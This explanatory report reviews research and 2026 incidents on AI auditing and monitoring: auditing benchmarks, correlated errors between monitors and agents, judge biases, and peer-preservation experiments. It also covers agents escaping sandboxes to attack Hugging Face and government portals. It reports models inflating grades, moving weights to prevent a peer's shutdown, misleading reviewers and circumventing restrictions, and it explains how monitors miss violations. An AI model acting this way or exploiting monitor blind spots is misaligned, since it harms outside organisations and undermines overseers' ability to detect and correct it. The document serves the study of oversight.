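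Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read. One reader of Anthropic's post said that the agents had missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including deliberate underperformance on research.

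*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and harder test. It is the set of 56 models on which questioning the models worked better than examining their internals. Each of 14 behaviours has four models, which combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two kinds of training not to confess it. Before this training, some groups of models admitted the behaviour in about half of their answers to direct questions. Afterwards, the most thoroughly trained models admitted it in 2% or less.

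An AI investigator limited to ordinary conversation found the behaviour about 37% of the time, and the best additional tools raised this to just over 50%. It easily identified flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply. It struggled much more with a model that was unusually positive only when it thought it was talking to a researcher from Anthropic, since the model behaved normally with everyone else. These rates are generous in one way, because the investigator could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, while in real use somebody would have to check them all.

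Auditors do better when a model makes no attempt to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. Five models is a very small sample, and Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

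Planting a fault is the only way to be sure what an auditor should find, but it makes the results hard to generalize. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident in ordinary training. The models investigated in *AuditBench* are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is probably less capable than the Claude model that investigated them. A weaker auditor facing a stronger model would presumably find fewer faults, but these experiments don't show how many fewer.

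Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an auditing tool that doesn't depend on planted faults. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, an auditor model plays it out with the target over many turns, and a judge model scores the conversation on 36 qualities, such as whether the target deceived the user. For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 situations on 14 models, with five models each serving as auditor and judge. This produced 7,770 conversations and 38,850 sets of scores.

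The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how many faults the tool misses, because nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, staged obviously artificial scenes or gave up after one refusal. The judge sometimes invented details until Anthropic made it quote the conversation first. Anthropic found that the auditor works best with specific instructions, because models weren't very good at inventing strategies on their own, so people still had to supply most of the ideas about what might go wrong.

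In one set of Petri conversations, models working inside fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some took on a monitor's job by trying to report it to outsiders. They occasionally did this even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the ocean. They seem to have responded partly to how much the story sounded like one about wrongdoing, which is a worrying tendency in a monitor.

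Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Because models can often recognise a test, the company added measures in *Petri 2.0* (2026) to make the conversations more realistic.

### AI systems that correct other models

A chain of overseers must correct faults as well as find them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct them. For each of ten common failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, ran them and compared results on a shared leaderboard. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

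They scored each attempt by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. A model that went from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results. For two benchmarks, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other counts as 40%. Closing nothing on any benchmark makes the whole score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

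The results come from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
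| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
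| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents never saw, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in Petri conversations. These results are much better evidence than a high score on the original benchmarks alone.

The effect on the model's general abilities is less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged these abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues first described the methods as "preserving general capability". In the revised paper, they rightly added the word "largely" to that description and dropped "reliably" from the title.

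The comparison with people attracted the most attention. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

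The size of the agents' advantage also depends on the statistic used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%. But the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person working without feedback got fairly close. Chen and colleagues reasonably take the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

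In the main experiment, a very capable model corrected very small ones, so it provides little evidence about weak overseers. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

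This is the closest anyone has come to testing a real link in a chain, and it went surprisingly well. But the two models were very close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 was also improving the same Petri score that Chen and colleagues used to judge it, with no separate test. The main experiment does suggest that the approach might work across larger gaps, because about three-quarters of the methods used material that the target model had written itself, so the corrector didn't need to produce better answers than the target could.

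The agents needed monitoring too. One monitor read their code before each run, and another read the complete records afterwards and found rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the violations the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues didn't plant any to measure what share it would catch. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to break the rules in its written reasoning, which later models may not do.

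### Where checking was easier than doing

Backdoor Code gives the best support for the claim that weaker models can monitor stronger ones. Even the strongest Houdinis, the models that wrote flawed programs, won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, the models that tried to detect the flaws. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their flawed programs worked, but their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis. Greater capability should therefore stop helping Houdinis once all their programs work, so the estimate that Guards would succeed only 10% of the time at a 400-point gap looks too pessimistic. However, the programs were short, and Guards were scored only on programs that contained a flaw, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would have won every time.

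In Mafia, greater ability helped players detect a liar more than it helped the liar. In Wargames, it helped the monitor but not the AI trying to escape. The Wargames result may reflect the third model, which narrated the story and decided who won, more than the players' abilities. That model kept reusing the same plots, and in 12% of the games the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma. Engels and colleagues accept that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out.

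Experiments on auditing for hidden behaviour suggest the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues successfully planted such behaviour in all 56 models, but their best-equipped investigator found it only about half the time. When the investigator failed, it had often already seen the evidence but dismissed the telling reply as a quirk or followed a false lead. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that "verifying evidence is harder than surfacing it". A better search tool can't fix this problem if the auditor doesn't recognise the evidence the tool finds.

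Attempts to correct the ten failures were easy to check because people had already built the benchmarks, and a program could score each attempt within about half an hour. But a single benchmark was misleading. When the agents worked to improve their score on one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests of the same failure. Quick checking therefore depended on people first doing the difficult work of deciding what to measure and finding several different ways to measure it.

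The first way automated correction could go wrong, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a failure nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark. They also list failures that appear only after days of work and so allow far fewer attempts. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation from those of earlier ones. Researchers could test its predictions on past models, but only against failures that somebody eventually found.

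## Experiments on errors that monitors share with the systems they check

A company that doesn't trust its monitor can add another, but how much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same violations. Suppose each misses 10%. Both miss 1% of violations if their misses are independent, and 10% if they always miss the same ones. For the cases in between, let p be the share that each monitor misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

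p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, more than five times what independence would give.

The formula also applies to a monitor and the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the monitor checks each answer by working out its own, which is also wrong 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, and the monitor approves all of those answers. It catches only 45% of the agent's mistakes, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. Testing the monitor by itself wouldn't reveal the difference, because it gets 90% of the questions right either way.

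### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It covered every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
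| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models did, by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

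Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer, which would also make accurate models look more alike. But answer keys would have to be wrong very often to explain the whole gap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because they are both usually right. On yes-or-no questions, independent models of this kind would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The measure takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most there could be:

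similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The agent and monitor in the example above have this similarity, since they are both right on 85.5% of questions and both wrong on 5.5%. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

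Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models are now old and the tests were multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show how similar today's best models are when they review an agent's code. But it is a reason not to expect shared mistakes to disappear as models improve.

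### What a panel of judges is worth

If models make the same mistakes, a vote among them won't remove those mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

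The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it looked. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

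Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' disagreements with most people may not have been mistakes. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs that at least 80% of people agreed about, and 2.0 on a different test with fixed correct answers.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. A company can identify the best model only if it already has questions with known answers.

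### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, the largest model in the Qwen 2.5 family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of a much larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

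Shared errors would produce this result even without favouritism. A judge that treats a false statement as true will approve it in anyone's answer, and models similar to the judge are more likely to make that statement. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A monitor weaker than its target could therefore raise false alarms about the target's best work.

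Judges also have preferences that don't depend on factual knowledge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose between two answers in 9,312 comparisons. Each judge assessed only answers from other models, either in its own family or in the other three.

This kind of bias is easy to mismeasure, because a Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may be biased or may be picking the better answers. The simplest measure made Qwen look heavily biased and another model family, Yi, look unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much support different judges gave the same family's answers. By this measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and the average for all four families was 6.7.

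Familiarity is the most likely explanation. On average, each word of an answer from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as a word from another family. Controlling for this difference removed 61% of the family effect, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the effect. A much larger problem was that the judges changed their choice 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

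### Models that check their own work

A monitor most closely resembles the system it checks when both are the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the same actions in two settings. In one, a user presented the action to the model in a new conversation. In the other, the model gave its rating immediately after the action, in the same conversation.

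In a test on code patches, a model acting as monitor in a new conversation rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model was asked for the rating in a follow-up question after writing the patch, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve insecure code in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one.

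Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the layout of the conversation and was strongest when the model really had just produced the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) claims in its title that explicit labels do have an effect, so whether they matter isn't settled.

Many companies would miss the problem because they test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by another model or a person. On examples like these, the monitor in the coding test did equally well in both settings. A company can remedy the problem by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict, which takes only a little more computing than a follow-up question.

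### Whether models protect one another

A monitor could also recognise a violation and not report it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect another model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to.

In one scenario, a model grades 20 answers by another AI agent, and under company rules an agent with a low score will be shut down. The answers are bad enough to fail, but some models inflated the grades. In other scenarios, models changed a setting to prevent the shutdown or moved the other agent's weights to a safe server. Models protected the other agent even when it had been uncooperative, but they did so more often when the two had worked well together, with rates as high as 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer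 (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

But the prompts made the relationship hard to overlook. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, explains that the model learns about its past work with the other agent from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. The record includes a trust score, such as 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague. Toback (2026) reports in *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* that the instructions in one experiment came from a fictional company called OpenBrain. Few real monitors are told that they have a good relationship with the system they are checking, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

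The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios for five of the models, but not always its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers couldn't reproduce those figures either when they ran the model again with the same setup.

The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is the best evidence against describing the behaviour as solidarity among AI systems. The models may have learned to avoid harming anyone who seems to have something at stake, and applied this too widely. They may also have been continuing a story in which a loyal colleague helps a friend. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

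Simple confusion seems unlikely to explain why Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, because in 99% of those cases its chain of thought acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. But that figure relies on another language model to categorize the chains of thought, and a written reason isn't always the real cause. Some models, especially two versions of Claude, openly refused to take part in a shutdown. Open refusal can be inconvenient, but the people in charge know about it, whereas a false grade misleads them.

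People who rely on a judge model's grade have little reason to care whether it meant to deceive them, but the cause matters more for choosing a remedy. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that three judges flagged fewer unsafe answers when they knew their verdicts would have consequences for the model being judged, with an average relative drop of about 17% in the cases most affected. The judges also tended to be more lenient when the verdict would decide whether to release the model, which should have made them stricter, so a wish to protect the model can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, it seems sensible not to tell a monitor what will happen to the system it checks, or about any history between them.

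Deliberate coordination between a monitor and its target would be more dangerous than any of these biases, because their record on ordinary tasks might not reveal it. Khullar and colleagues point out, however, that a monitor can judge its own work leniently without planning to. Showing that a model isn't scheming therefore doesn't show that it will report its own violations.

### How much the remedies help

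Choosing a monitor from a different developer, as is usually advised, barely reduced shared errors in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. For two monitors that each miss 10% of violations, that difference would reduce the share both miss from about 4.9% to 4.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The three most similar pairs in the panel all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Using a different developer does remove the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, so the advice is worth following where doing so is easy.

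Giving monitors different information is more promising, since some shared errors come from shared evidence. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has finished a task on a computer. In every family of judges, the most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on screenshots of what it had done. A judge from another developer will probably make the same mistake if it reads the same account. Auto mode avoids this by removing the agent's prose from the monitor's input.

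*JuryProbe* (2026) applies the same idea to panels of judges that check facts from memory. When the judges approve a claim but are likely to share a blind spot, the system checks the claim against evidence. This reserves the resource-intensive check for cases where the judges' agreement is least trustworthy.

Simple checkers that don't write text can also help because they fail for different reasons. Paraphrases confused the small program that Kumar and colleagues tested, but a large language model usually handles them well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends using fixed, rule-based checks alongside an AI judge, after finding that judges reward tidy code and give too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. Running the tests exposes many of those faults, however tidy the code is. But a specialised judge isn't always less biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated,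 but Biased?* (2026) compared typed decision models, a specialised kind of judge, with ordinary language models. Features that should have been irrelevant, such as an appeal to authority, changed 11.5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the median specialised judge and 9.7 for the median language model from 2026.

People seem to be the most independent checkers available. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, around twice as many as the nine models. This estimate is rough because it treats people as interchangeable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias that is much weaker in people. Language models' ratings of an answer's wordiness had a 0.87 correlation with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A panel of models wouldn't correct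 this bias, because all the models share it.

People also notice when an LLM judge gives a minor error too much weight. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent reviewing a contract correctly identified a clause that locked the customer in for three years. The judge failed the agent for not mentioning a punctuation error, but a human expert overruled that decision.

AI judges can't replace many of these human checks when the model being measured is at least as capable as the judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge can then at most halve the number of correct labels needed. If an accurate estimate would take 1,000 labels from human experts without the judge, it would still take at least 500 with it.

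### Choosing between a strong monitor and a different one

The most capable monitor available is often the model most similar to the one it would check, such as an earlier version or another copy. A company may have to choose between that monitor and a weaker model that makes different mistakes.

Suppose again that an agent gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and that the monitor objects whenever its own answer differs. If the monitor is wrong with probability q, the chance that both are wrong is:

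pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table applies this to three invented monitors.

| Monitor | Its own error rate | Correlation with the agent | Wrong answers it approves | Right answers it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% of all answers | 4.5% of all answers |
| Weaker and less similar | 20% | 0.2 | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| Much weaker, unrelated | 30% | 0 | 3.0% | 27.0% |

The weakest monitor misses the fewest mistakes, but it also flags six times as many correct answers as the closely related monitor does. That many false alarms might be acceptable for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's data, but would make ordinary work impossible.

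Weak models also have more biases of their own. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of one small model's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of verdicts from a stronger group. A company therefore shouldn't choose a weak monitor just because it differs from the system it checks.

The company can reasonably have a monitor closely related to the system it checks review every action, and send only the riskiest actions to a less similar monitor or a person. It can test whether the extra check is worthwhile by planting violations and counting how many get past both checks.

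## What AI monitors caught and missed in real use

Unlike researchers who plant violations, a company that monitors its own agents doesn't know how many violations there are to find. It knows only about the ones somebody noticed, so it can't calculate its monitor's recall. But its records can show things an experiment can't, such as which systems nobody was monitoring, how long an alert took to reach a person, and what that person did next.

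### Monitoring coding agents every day

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the work that coding agents did for its own staff. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most capable models. It read everything the agent had seen, as well as the agent's chain of thought and commands. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

The monitor caught agents working around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and, occasionally, trying to manipulate users. In one case, an automated script repeatedly prompted an agent for the time, and the agent eventually replied with instructions to delete files. OpenAI attributed the reply to confusion.

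The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and others they hadn't. Matching employee reports is an easy test, because employees mostly notice behaviour that gets in their way. OpenAI found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance, but deliberate underperformance is very hard for a monitor to recognise.

When such a capable model checks its own kind, the monitor may make the same errors as the agent. OpenAI also ran other monitors on each session, including older models, which should help a little. The misbehaviour OpenAI found came mostly from agents that pushed too hard to finish their tasks, and a monitor has no obvious reason to conceal that. Shared errors would matter much more if the models had aims of their own to hide.

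The monitor didn't cover the remaining 0.1% of coding work, which came from unusual or local setups. The larger gap was in non-coding work, which the percentage didn't include.

OpenAI's long-running model, which the company paused and later restored to limited use, had already caused a problem that no alert could undo. OpenAI had entered the model in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The post did little harm, but leaked customer data would have been just as hard to take back.

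One of the supposedly low-severity actions OpenAI's new monitor missed in the replay test was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out. Rating such cases by what happened rather than by what the model tried to do makes the monitor look better.

OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though its staff and monitor could have missed some. The company didn't report how many sessions the monitor read, how many alerts it raised or how many of those were false. It deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and has been tuning it to interrupt less often. Tests built from earlier failures can't show whether this tuning has made the monitor worse at catching new kinds of failure.

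### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that report on 20 July 2026. That day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Many agents therefore looked for ways to cheat. The test's designers meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

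According to OpenAI's technical report, warnings began well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in the hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

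Late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that they had been misusing. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But the incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

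The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, the cybersecurity tool raised an alert about different activity inside OpenAI. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity tool itself. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

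People or software had noticed serious misbehaviour at least three times before the attack, so detection was not the main failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This may be partly because staff had no suitable category for what they saw. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its traditional types of safety or security incident, and staff could easily mistake an alert about agents cheating in a hacking test for a sign that the test was working as intended.

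None of the alerts that OpenAI describes came from a language model reading the agents' work. The company had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents, not on research work such as this test. The attack therefore doesn't help much in judging how well AI monitors work, but it is strong evidence that a company can use an AI monitor widely and still not apply it to the company's most dangerous activity.

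OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI improved its methods after studying this attack, so detecting it in the records doesn't show how the monitor would handle a different attack. A later model that reveals less in its reasoning could also be harder to catch.

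An earlier alert might not have been enough, since after the alert on 27 June, staff confirmed that the activity was real but let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for responding to the most severe alerts may help more than the new monitor. If the rule had applied on 27 June, staff would have had to stop the test two weeks before the attack.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

The other incidents of 2026 differ widely in how long they took to come to light.

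| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who or what brought it to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | from April | by 30 July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | from May | before September | outside researchers | September |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | a review of old runs | late September |
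| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, and an alert at OpenAI | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions in training | 20 September | by 25 September | OpenAI | by 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a New South Wales government site | around the end of September | within 48 hours | a live alarm | by 6 October |

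An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public statistics, but OpenAI says it saw no patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing old training incidents because of the Hugging Face attack.

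Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. They waited another four weeks before emailing the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

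Even a perfect monitor would have removed only the first eight weeks of this delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. But the agency needed to repair the portal whether or not OpenAI understood why its agent had broken in.

Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier twelve weeks, but the alarm still came too late to prevent the breach.

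Anthropic had similar problems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches went back to April. Any monitoring in place didn't prevent them. Like OpenAI's hacking test, these tests encouraged models to attack, which makes setup mistakes especially dangerous.

OpenAI had extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training of its frontier models before the September incident, so a monitor was presumably running. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent contacted an outside chatbot during training, and that OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused other work with its most capable models. This response was much stronger than the one in June, although contacting a chatbot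 was far less serious than taking control of an internal service.

Ordinary security software made some of the detections. It raised the alerts at OpenAI in June and July. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used real outside accounts and services without permission. OpenAI reports that the institute discovered this on 28 July, after its security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer. Such software doesn't need to interpret what an agent is trying to do, so it may catch behaviour that a language model would judge acceptable.

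### Searching old records with AI

The review that found the Medicare breach spanned billions of training and test runs, far more than people could read. By October, OpenAI was using its models to help search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

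This is probably the best evidence from real use that AI can find violations people have missed. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it. But searching old records can only help people repair the damage and keep it from happening again.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows in more detail how well AI does this kind of work. At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

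The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was partly investigating itself, because it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

These AI investigators made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI investigator didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second investigator to review the case, it suggested the first might have been too harsh, because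 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

That is a disturbing excuse for a monitor to accept. Accepting it resembles the leniency that experiments have found in judges assessing models similar to themselves, although the investigators may have done so simply because they read so much of the agents' own reasoning. METR saw no sign that they were lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

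METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both statements seem right, and they apply to anyone who relies on AI monitors at this scale, where the monitor is worse than a careful human reader but no human could get through the material.

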